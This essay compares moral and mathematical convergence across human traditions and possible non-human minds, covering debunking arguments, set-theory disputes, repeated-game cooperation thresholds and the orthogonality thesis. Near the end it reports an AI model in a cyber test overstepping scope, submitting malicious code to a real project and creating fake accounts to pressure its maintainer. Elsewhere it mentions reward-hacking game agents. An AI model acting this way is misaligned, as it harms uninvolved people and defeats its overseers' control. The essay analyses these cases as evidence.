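In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy with no training in geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of a 2 by 2 square. The boy suggests doubling the sides, but that gives an area of 16, not 8. He then tries sides of 3, which gives 9. Socrates puts four 2 by 2 squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half, so the tilted square has half the total area of 16, which is 8. The boy can count the halves himself, so he doesn't have to trust Socrates.

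A calculation works the same way. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) includes an example from the philosopher G. E. Moore, in which a man adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34 because he took 5 + 7 to be 25. Someone who gets 21 can go through the sum with him until they find the step where they differ. That step is small enough for both to check, even if they have different religions and dislike each other. Moore thought people make the same kind of mistake in ethics, but are much harder to convince of it because the subject is so intricate.

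People can check some moral arguments for a faulty step, as they can a mathematical proof. For example, a vegetarian might ask a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming what is wrong with the argument that if one is wrong, so is the other. But the dog owner can resolve the inconsistency either by rejecting factory farming or by accepting dog fighting.

According to Clarke-Doane, mathematics has this problem too. A proof shows only that a theorem follows from its axioms, and anyone could choose some moral axioms and prove moral theorems from them. Mathematical axioms are not always obvious, either. The Axiom of Replacement, for example, says that if a rule assigns one thing to each member of a set, those things also form a set. Mathematicians accept it largely because it lets them prove other claims that they find plausible, and they could in principle reject it if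 it led to enough implausible ones. Many moral philosophers also adjust principles and particular judgements to fit each other, a method they call "reflective equilibrium".

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks proof makes all of mathematics certain, but the historical cases still differ. People checking the square-in-square proof reach steps they all accept long before they get to the axioms of set theory, whereas Confucius and the governor disagree almost immediately about whether a son should report his father.

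Self-interest may explain part of the difference, since people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. But people also have interests in mathematical answers. A farmer taxed by area would prefer the tax collector to use an area of 71.6 for his round field, and the collector would prefer 75. They could still settle the disagreement by covering the field with small squares and counting them.

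### Whether survival required true arithmetic

Many philosophers think evolution threatens moral realism but not mathematical realism. Richard Joyce accepts a debunking explanation of moral beliefs, but argues that nobody can explain how believing 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that 1 + 1 does equal 2. Suppose one lion is hiding behind each of two bushes. Someone who believes 1 + 1 = 2 stays away, while someone who believes 1 + 1 = 0 walks past and gets eaten.

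Clarke-Doane (2012), in *Morality and Mathematics*, argues that the evolutionary challenge is just as strong against mathematical realism. A later paper, Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, goes back over the lions. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. On a realist reading, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, which are abstract objects and can't cause anything.
2. The survivor benefited from a fact about lions. If there is exactly one behind the left bush and exactly one behind the right, and no lion is behind both, then there are exactly two behind the bushes.
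3. This fact is a truth of logic and doesn't involve numbers. "Exactly two lions" just means that there is a lion, and a different lion, and no other lion.
4. People who believed that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have had the same advantage even if the truths about numbers had been quite different.
5. So the usefulness of arithmetic doesn't show that evolution made people sensitive to truths about numbers, just as the usefulness of moral beliefs doesn't show that it made them sensitive to moral truths.

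One objection is that a truth about lions can't explain why the belief was useful in general, since our ancestors also had to count wolves and children. We could state the point for all properties at once in a more powerful logic, but philosophers often find our knowledge of that logic as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. Clarke-Doane suggests using a template with a blank in place of "lion" instead. This seems good enough, because evolution works through particular dangers, so the explanation doesn't require a single truth that covers them all.

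Leng raises a more serious objection in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*. Hume's Principle says that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired off with none left over. Leng argues that nothing could count as the numbers unless it obeyed this principle. If so, we can't coherently imagine that 1 + 1 = 0 while one lion and another lion still make two, because the principle ties facts about numbers to facts about how many lions there are. Even people who don't believe numbers exist can accept that numbers would have to be like this.

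This reply works well for small sums, the only ones that matter for the lions. But it doesn't clearly favour mathematics over morality, because Leng thinks moral realists have a comparable defence. They can say that, by the meaning of moral terms, two situations can differ morally only if they also differ in some natural respect. This principle is less informative than Hume's, because it only requires people to judge identical cases alike, and someone could do that while believing that it is always wrong to help one's brother.

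Clarke-Doane uses the parity argument to question whether debunking works in ethics or mathematics, not to cast doubt on arithmetic. One way to undermine a belief is to show that we could easily have held a false one instead. But if evolution made certain basic moral beliefs inevitable, we couldn't easily have held different ones. And basic moral truths, if there are any, are usually thought to hold necessarily, so true beliefs about them couldn't easily have been false. Stressing how deeply evolution shaped our morals may therefore help the realist answer the debunker.

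This defence is for people who already have reason to think their moral beliefs are true. It doesn't make agreement evidence of truth, because inevitable beliefs would be just as common if they were false. For the mathematical cases, the lion argument divides the first explanation in two. Surveyors in Mesopotamia and China detected something true about fields and diagonals, but their success in measuring fields doesn't show whether they also detected truths about abstract objects.

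### Disagreement over axioms

Set theory is the study of collections, and mathematicians can express nearly all of their subject in it. Most use a standard set of axioms called ZFC. *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (Jonas 2019) describes several disputes about these axioms and their accompanying logic. For example, one axiom implies that no set is a member of itself. The logician George Boolos thought that sets without this restriction would be pathological, while Peter Aczel objected that the restriction shuts out useful new ideas.

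Other disputes are about what counts as a proof. One concerns a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives an example, because the result is √2 squared, which is 2. Most mathematicians accept this proof. Intuitionists, who think a mathematical claim is true only if there is a way to prove it, don't accept it as it stands, because it assumes one of the two cases must hold without establishing which.

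A few mathematicians have rejected even simpler claims. Clarke-Doane mentions Edward Nelson, who denied that every natural number has a successor, and Hermann Weyl, who rejected a basic principle of calculus, that any set of real numbers with an upper bound has a lowest upper bound. For example, the numbers whose squares are less than 2 all lie below 1.5, so 1.5 is an upper bound, and the lowest upper bound is √2.

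The most famous dispute concerns the continuum hypothesis. Two infinite collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly, as the whole numbers do with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on). Georg Cantor proved that any pairing of the whole numbers with the real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, leaves out some real numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. In 1938 Kurt Gödel showed that the ZFC axioms can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed they can't prove it either (both results assume the axioms are consistent).

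Some set theorists therefore want new axioms, but the candidates conflict. When Jonas was writing, Hugh Woodin was working on a proposal that would make the continuum hypothesis true, while a rival axiom, Martin's maximum, makes it false.

Clarke-Doane argues that these disputes are in one way more troubling than moral ones, because mathematicians have little personal or religious interest in the outcome, so bias is a less plausible explanation. In *Intuition and Observation* (2023), Ash and Clarke-Doane also question whether intuitions support axioms the way observations support scientific laws. Scientists largely agree about what they have observed, but mathematicians have conflicting intuitions about sets.

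### Rival axioms and rival duties

Jonas replies that mathematicians on both sides can be right. Pluralists hold that there are many universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins, a pluralist, considers the question settled because mathematicians know in detail how to build universes of each kind. If pluralists are right, a dispute about axioms is about which universes are most interesting or useful to study.

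Pluralism also gives mathematical realists an answer to the debunker. If every consistent theory describes something, people who had evolved to accept different axioms would have had true beliefs about a different structure. For example, there is an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, because its numbers cycle like the hours on a two-hour clock. Using it to count lions could be fatal, but the mistake would be in applying it to lions.

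Jonas thinks moral realists can't give the same answer. In her example, Peter thinks people who murder for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks they should be imprisoned for life. If each is right relative to a different culture, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. People also use moral judgements to decide what to do in the one world they share, where a court can't both execute a murderer and keep him in prison for life.

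Some mathematicians reject pluralism and think the continuum hypothesis has a single answer. Jonas says this doesn't matter, because pluralism only has to be a coherent option for realists. Its coherence is enough to show that realists need not treat every dispute about axioms as a mistake by one side, but showing that nobody has made a mistake would require pluralism to be true.

Clarke-Doane (2024) explains in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* that pluralism also has limits. If a computer searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, it seems that it must either find one eventually or run for ever, and that the outcome doesn't depend on which mathematical universe one prefers. Pluralists need a definite answer about whether such a proof exists, because they accept only consistent theories. Clarke-Doane therefore makes an exception for arithmetic. This doesn't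 undermine Jonas's reply, since the serious disputes are mostly about infinite sets.

Her claim that moral pluralism is incoherent is more doubtful. Clarke-Doane suggests in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that moral pluralism may be easier to defend than pluralism about sets. Suppose that "ought" applies to killing one person to save five, and a similar concept, "ought*", applies to letting the five die. There could be objective facts about both, just as there are facts about both flat and curved geometries. Once a geometer knows the facts about both geometries, no geometrical question remains, but someone who knows what they ought and ought* to do still has to choose whether to kill the one person.

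Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact, not even a moral one, settles what to do. A moral realist could reply that someone who knows what they ought to do and still asks whether to do it has misunderstood the word "ought". Sarah McGrath suggests that moral concepts might not have rivals like "ought*", just as some philosophers think nothing is almost but not quite consciousness. Clarke-Doane answers that even if there were only one set of moral facts, people could still ask whether to be guided by them. That question at least makes sense, since people who believe they have a duty sometimes wonder whether to act on it.

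Jonas's contrast therefore holds in a modified form, as a contrast between describing things and deciding what to do, whether or not there are many sets of moral facts. A mathematician can assume the continuum hypothesis, then assume its denial, and learn something true each time, but the son of the sheep thief can't both testify and keep quiet. However, not every moral disagreement forces a common decision. Two distant societies can keep different marriage customs, and the conflict becomes practical only if they have to share a law or someone has to choose between them.

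### Elementary results and abstract objects

Disputes over axioms do little to weaken the evidence that separate traditions found the same results, because those results barely depend on the disputed axioms. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its denial to ZFC yields no new theorems of ordinary arithmetic, so neither could affect the triangles on Plimpton 322 or the way to write 3,645 in base 60. Intuitionists can prove the Kerala series by their own stricter methods. A mathematician who rejects infinity altogether would not accept the series as a statement about an endless sum, but could still check that ten terms and Mādhava's third correction give 3.14159271.

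Because the cases are so elementary, they are also limited in what they can show about mathematical objects. The philosopher Hartry Field thinks that numbers don't exist and that "2 is prime" is, strictly speaking, untrue. He can still accept that a rectangular plot with sides of 3 and 4 has a diagonal of 5, because he can read this as a claim about lengths of rope. The best-known argument for the existence of numbers is that physics needs them. Field tried to show that it doesn't, and a second discovery of the 3-4-5 triangle doesn't help decide whether he succeeded.

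## What each convergence predicts for non-human minds

An agreement among people should carry over to another mind only if that mind meets the conditions that caused the agreement. Any creature that lays out rectangular plots could use the 3-4-5 triangle, whether or not numbers exist, but a creature that drifts through open water and never builds anything might have no use for it. The conditions for elementary mathematics are easy to meet, but those for cooperative rules are harder, and a very powerful mind may not meet them at all.

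### When another mind would find the same mathematics

A mind needs stable objects to count or measure. Sheep, bricks and fields stay separate while someone counts them, but two drops of water can merge into one. A mind that dealt only with things that merge and divide would get little help from arithmetic, even though 1 + 1 = 2 would still be true.

The mind also needs a use for the result. Mesopotamian surveyors had fields to measure, and Kerala astronomers had tables to calculate. Once a subject exists, though, curiosity can lead people to develop it further than its uses require, as Mādhava's value of π shows.

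Finally, the mind needs a way to check its answers, such as measuring a diagonal or doing the sum again by another method. Errors can last where nobody checks closely, as the rule that treats π as 3 did in both Babylonia and China.

Any species whose radio signals people could detect would almost certainly meet all three conditions. Its engineers must have measured lengths and times, and they would have learned whether their calculations were right when they switched on the transmitter. They should know the relation between the sides of a right-angled triangle and agree that π is about 3.14159. But they might never have discovered the Mādhava-Leibniz series, because it is a slow way to calculate π. There is also no particular reason to expect them to count in tens or to deduce geometry from axioms.

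Failing to discover a result is different from disagreeing with it. If the drifting creature could understand a drawing, it could follow the rearrangement of four triangles inside a square and see that the areas match. So it is safer to predict that other minds could come to accept human mathematics than that they already have it.

### When cooperation pays

Game theory gives one exact condition for cooperative rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both cheat, each gets P (the punishment). If only one cheats, the cheat gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). Since T > R > P > S, a player gets more from a single round by cheating, whatever the other does.

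Repetition can change this. Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats δ as the probability of another round, but δ can also reflect impatience. Suppose too that the other player uses permanent retaliation, cooperating until someone cheats and always cheating after that.

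1. A player who always cooperates gets R in every round. In total this is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ).
2. A player who cheats gets T once and then P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP.
4. Rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A player with a δ of 0.6 gets 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by cheating. With a δ of 0.4, the player gets 5 by cooperating and about 5.7 by cheating. The same calculation with T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0 gives the result in the earlier example of swapping favours, where honesty was the better choice if the chance of meeting again was more than 1/3.

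The formula also shows that patience can make up for small gains. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0, which means the reward plus δ must be at least 1. An impatient mind can still meet this condition if it gains a lot from cooperation, but one that gains little has to care about the future almost as much as the present.

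*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) separates what a cheat gains from what a cheat loses. Cheating gains T − R once and then costs R − P in every later round. If a player does nearly as well after cooperation ends, the threat of ending it is weak. Keeping T at 5 and R at 3, the threshold rises with P like this:

| Payoff per round after cooperation ends (P) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
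|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 or more | none |

In the last row the game is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because the player doesn't lose anything when cooperation ends. Retaliation gives such a mind no reason to behave well, however patient it is.

Even above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not inevitable. If both players always cheat, neither can do better by changing alone. Patient players can also sustain very unequal arrangements. Suppose S is 0, one player cheats in every second round, and the other puts up with it. The cheat averages 4 per round and the victim 1.5, which is still more than the 1 each would get from constant cheating. Neither player therefore gains by departing from this pattern if both have a δ of 0.85 and any departure ends all cooperation. The game predicts that minds that need each other can have lasting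 rules, but not that those rules will be fair.

### A social species, a solitary mind and a very strong one

If the members of an alien species are individually weak, live a long time and keep meeting the same neighbours, then P is low and δ is high, so they have good reason to reward honest exchange and shun cheats. They would probably also have some way of deciding who keeps a disputed object, though not necessarily the human habit of favouring whoever had it first.

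Aliens' duties to relatives could be very different from ours. If they reproduced by cloning, relatedness between clone-mates in Hamilton's rule would be 1, and selection would favour helping a clone-mate whenever she gained more than the helper lost. If they released millions of eggs into the sea and never recognised their own young, they might have no duty to children.

Their rules also might not protect humans. People in the coin games tended to favour themselves and their own communities over distant strangers, and aliens could likewise be honest with one another while regarding us as outsiders. Both species could forbid theft among their own members and still steal from each other.

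A solitary mind, such as a single organism covering a whole planet, would have even less reason to share our rules. It could measure coastlines, predict tides and check its calculations, so it could do a lot of mathematics. But with nobody to trade with or steal from, it might never form the idea of a promise or of property. It could still care about the animals that lived on it, though the theory of cooperation doesn't predict that it would.

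A mind much stronger than its neighbours would understand the rules but might have little reason to keep them. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, notes that when players differ in patience, permanent retaliation works only if each player's discount factor, δ, is above the threshold. Similar reasoning applies when players differ in what they stand to lose. If P, the payoff when both sides defect, is 1 for the weaker side and 2.9 for the stronger, the weaker needs a δ of 0.5 and the stronger needs one of 0.95. If the stronger side can take by force as much as it would have got by trading, no δ is high enough.

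A strong mind might hold back because it isn't sure of staying the strongest and so still has something to lose. Or it might care about weaker minds for their own sake. Human history gives little reason to rely on either, since slaveholders held power over other people for thousands of years. Whether a powerful mind would treat us well therefore depends heavily on what it wants, and cooperation alone does little to determine that.

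### The convergent morality thesis

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks minds may also converge on what they want. Under his convergent morality thesis, some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would, after full reflection, want roughly the same things, and these would be roughly what we would end up thinking good. He puts the probability that the thesis is true at around 75%, up from 60% two years earlier, though he says the figure doesn't feel robust.

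His main evidence is that people who reflect can reach moral conclusions by arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. He also expects that clever people who have thought hard about a moral subject would move him towards their views more than he would move them towards his. If he were handing someone control of the universe, he would care less about their present opinions than about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what was right.

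He tests the idea on two imaginary societies, one whose members value paperclips above everything and one whose members value staples. Both would probably come to prohibit stealing and to use resources efficiently, because theft and waste would reduce how much they could make. But sharing these rules would not change their final goals, so if they had to divide a limited supply of steel wire, each would want all of it.

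Cotton-Barratt suspects that human morality also began as a means to an end, that of making more humans, but that reflection has since taken people beyond it. If so, he sees three possible outcomes:

- People's values eventually come apart, so that each person's reflection ends somewhere different (40%).
- Many people converge, but on something peculiar to humans (15%).
- People converge on something that some alien minds would share, perhaps mostly those that evolved in social groups (45%).

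Human minds are especially close to one another, since all living people share ancestors, a type of brain and feelings such as attachment to children. Cotton-Barratt's 15% for convergence among humans alone therefore looks too low. He gives this possibility his lowest probability because it treats human minds as specially close. The evidence from reflection also comes entirely from humans, and Cotton-Barratt says his intuitions are weaker for people from distant cultures. Conformity could explain some of the agreement, since people who reflect usually do so in each other's company.

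Part of the difference between the 45% and the 75% presumably comes from another route he considers, acausal trade, in which minds that never meet might each work out what the others would agree to and act on that imagined bargain. If his three figures covered every case, this route would have to succeed in more than half of the remaining 55% to bring the total to 75%, which is a lot to expect from a mechanism he says he doesn't understand well.

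The thesis is also weaker than it may sound. It would be true even if only a tenth of possible minds would end up agreeing with us and the rest would want something else. Anyone building a particular machine would still need to know which group it belonged to.

### Whether a mind that finds mathematics would find morality

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues more directly that a mind able to work out mathematical truths should also be able to work out moral ones, and would act on them if it were fully rational. According to the essay, a machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor. Nobody discovers these truths with the senses, and the essay treats moral truths as similar.

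The essay borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show how reason might change what someone wants. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. According to the essay, full rationality would probably end this indifference and would similarly stop a machine from wanting only paperclips. The essay still gives the orthogonality thesis about an even chance of being true.

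The comparison with mathematics leaves out how people correct their mistakes. If a machine designed to make paperclips got calculus wrong, it would build bad factories and make fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to find the error. A moral error might not reduce its output at all. General reasoning ability could help it in both subjects, but only its mathematical mistakes would show up in the results of its plans.

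A commenter on the essay compares moral assumptions to Euclid's postulates. Geometers took Euclid's parallel postulate for granted until they found consistent geometries without it. The commenter suggests that an intelligent being that didn't assume that happiness is good could reason its way to a coherent morality that we would consider evil. A moral realist can reply that a consistent morality can still be false, but that doesn't explain how the being would discover that its starting assumptions were wrong.

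Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence (an AI vastly more capable than humans) might be better than any human at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, but he denies that this would change its behaviour. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it will judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result. Becoming moral would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to do so. Dung compares this to someone whose goal is for their football team to win. Changing that goal might lead them to join the other side, which would make their team less likely to win.

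People seem to revise their deepest goals, which is a problem for this argument. Dung has two replies. First, humans' real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't remove. Second, humans may differ from AI, because the training of many AI systems appears to set their goals separately from their reasoning ability. The second reply is more convincing, since people sometimes starve themselves for a cause.

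The argument also works best for a mind with one clear goal. A mind with several vague and conflicting goals has no single standard for judging a change, so reflection might alter what it wants, as it often does for people. Dung's reasoning shows that a mind can gain knowledge without gaining good goals, but it leaves open whether minds will start with bad ones.

Dung discusses an argument from Olle Häggström that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would want to act on it. The argument combines moral realism with internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others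 to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller.

He answers the argument by assuming a strong form of internalism. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they say that the professor isn't really making moral judgements, only using the words. By the same reasoning, a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a sincere moral judgement, a conclusion that Dung says is not comforting.

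He also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to be very good at earning almost any reward, including worthless ones. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly to collect points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a much broader intelligence. If it couldn't, intelligence and goals would be connected after all.

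### Planning for lasting disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, think it unwise to plan on moral convergence even among humans. They point to disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think. People also find it hard to tell which of their rules are needed for cooperation and which are arbitrary, because breaking either kind brings the same punishment. In their view, societies hold together because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and AI should fit the norms of the community it works in.

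Leibo and colleagues compare accepting or rejecting rational convergence to choosing between Euclid's parallel postulate and its alternatives. But a geometer who chooses a postulate is deciding what to study, whereas minds will either converge or not, whatever anyone assumes. They recognise this when they say that convergence is something to study empirically. On that basis, their refusal to assume convergence on factual questions is too cautious about elementary mathematics, where people thousands of miles apart arrived at the same digits of π.

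Their advice suits the paperclip and staple societies. Discussion may never persuade either to want the other's product, but they could agree to divide the wire and appoint someone to enforce the division. This works only while neither is strong enough to take all the wire, the same limit as in the repeated game.

### What present AI systems can show

Today's AI systems are not an independent case of moral convergence, because their moral opinions come from human writing and human ratings. More capable models do tend to match human moral intuitions more closely, but Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, attribute this mostly to deliberate safety training rather than to intelligence itself. They say that capable models without such training don't show the same alignment. They also find that people are prone to misread this connection. In nine studies with 3,895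 participants, people tended to infer that a more intelligent machine was more moral, and even more motivated to do right. In two of these studies, participants rated an AI as more moral after reading that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent than they had before.

In mathematics, AI has done work it could not have copied. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after proof checkers written by different people had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,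 Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Claude learned its mathematics from people, so it doesn't count as another separate tradition. But it had no existing proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to copy, and people can accept the result without trusting Claude or following the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks don't explain the proof, and reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Humans and machines can therefore agree on a theorem while understanding it very differently, much as Babylonian scribes and Euclid did.

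Agreement with an AI about morals is less informative, because a model may not act on the answers it gives. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

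Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. While attacking, it often reasoned that its targets were only part of the simulation. If it believed this, it may have been mistaken about the facts rather than indifferent to harm. But Järviniemi and colleagues found this reasoning invalid, and it doesn't fit the model's answers to direct questions. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Either way, the model's ability to give the usual human moral judgment didn't reliably stop it from acting against that judgment.

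### An experiment without human morals

Agents never exposed to human moral opinions would provide better evidence. Lu describes something comparable in the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned with guidance from human play, but later versions learned by playing against themselves and found strategies that professional players went on to study. When a self-taught program makes the same moves as people, it is probably because those moves help it win.

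Reinforcement learning doesn't require any text, so researchers could study cooperation in a similar way:

1. Train many groups of agents separately, with different designs and no human writing. Separate training reduces Galton's problem, although groups with very similar designs would still not be fully independent.
2. Put each group in a world where agents can gather things, carry them and take them from one another. Reward each agent only for what it ends up with, since a reward for sharing would build in the researchers' own morals.
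3. Vary how likely agents are to meet again, how well they do alone and how much stronger some are than others.
4. Record conduct in neutral terms, such as "took an object that another agent was carrying", and separately record whether other agents retaliate against the taker or avoid it.

If cooperative rules are solutions to a shared problem, they should appear in some groups above the threshold and become rare as agents come to do equally well alone. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, for instance, the threshold is a 0.5 chance of meeting again, below which retaliation shouldn't sustain cooperation. Rules that depend on human psychology, perhaps including some purity rules, should not appear at all. If intelligent minds instead tend to discover moral truths and act on them, more capable agents should begin to spare weaker ones even when robbing them would carry no penalty. That result would be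 hard to explain by cooperation, and it would be much stronger evidence for moral realism than another survey of human societies.

With simple agents, researchers could test only whether behaviour carries over. An agent that retaliates against cheats need not think that cheating is wrong, and it would not meet Lu's conditions for having an ethics of its own. Testing for moral opinions would require agents that can state reasons, and such agents are usually trained on human language. Researchers could remove explicit discussions of right and wrong from the training data, but words such as "theft" and "betrayal" would still convey human moral judgements, and so would most stories. Agents that developed their own language would avoid this problem, but researchers would have to translate what they said without reading human morals into it.
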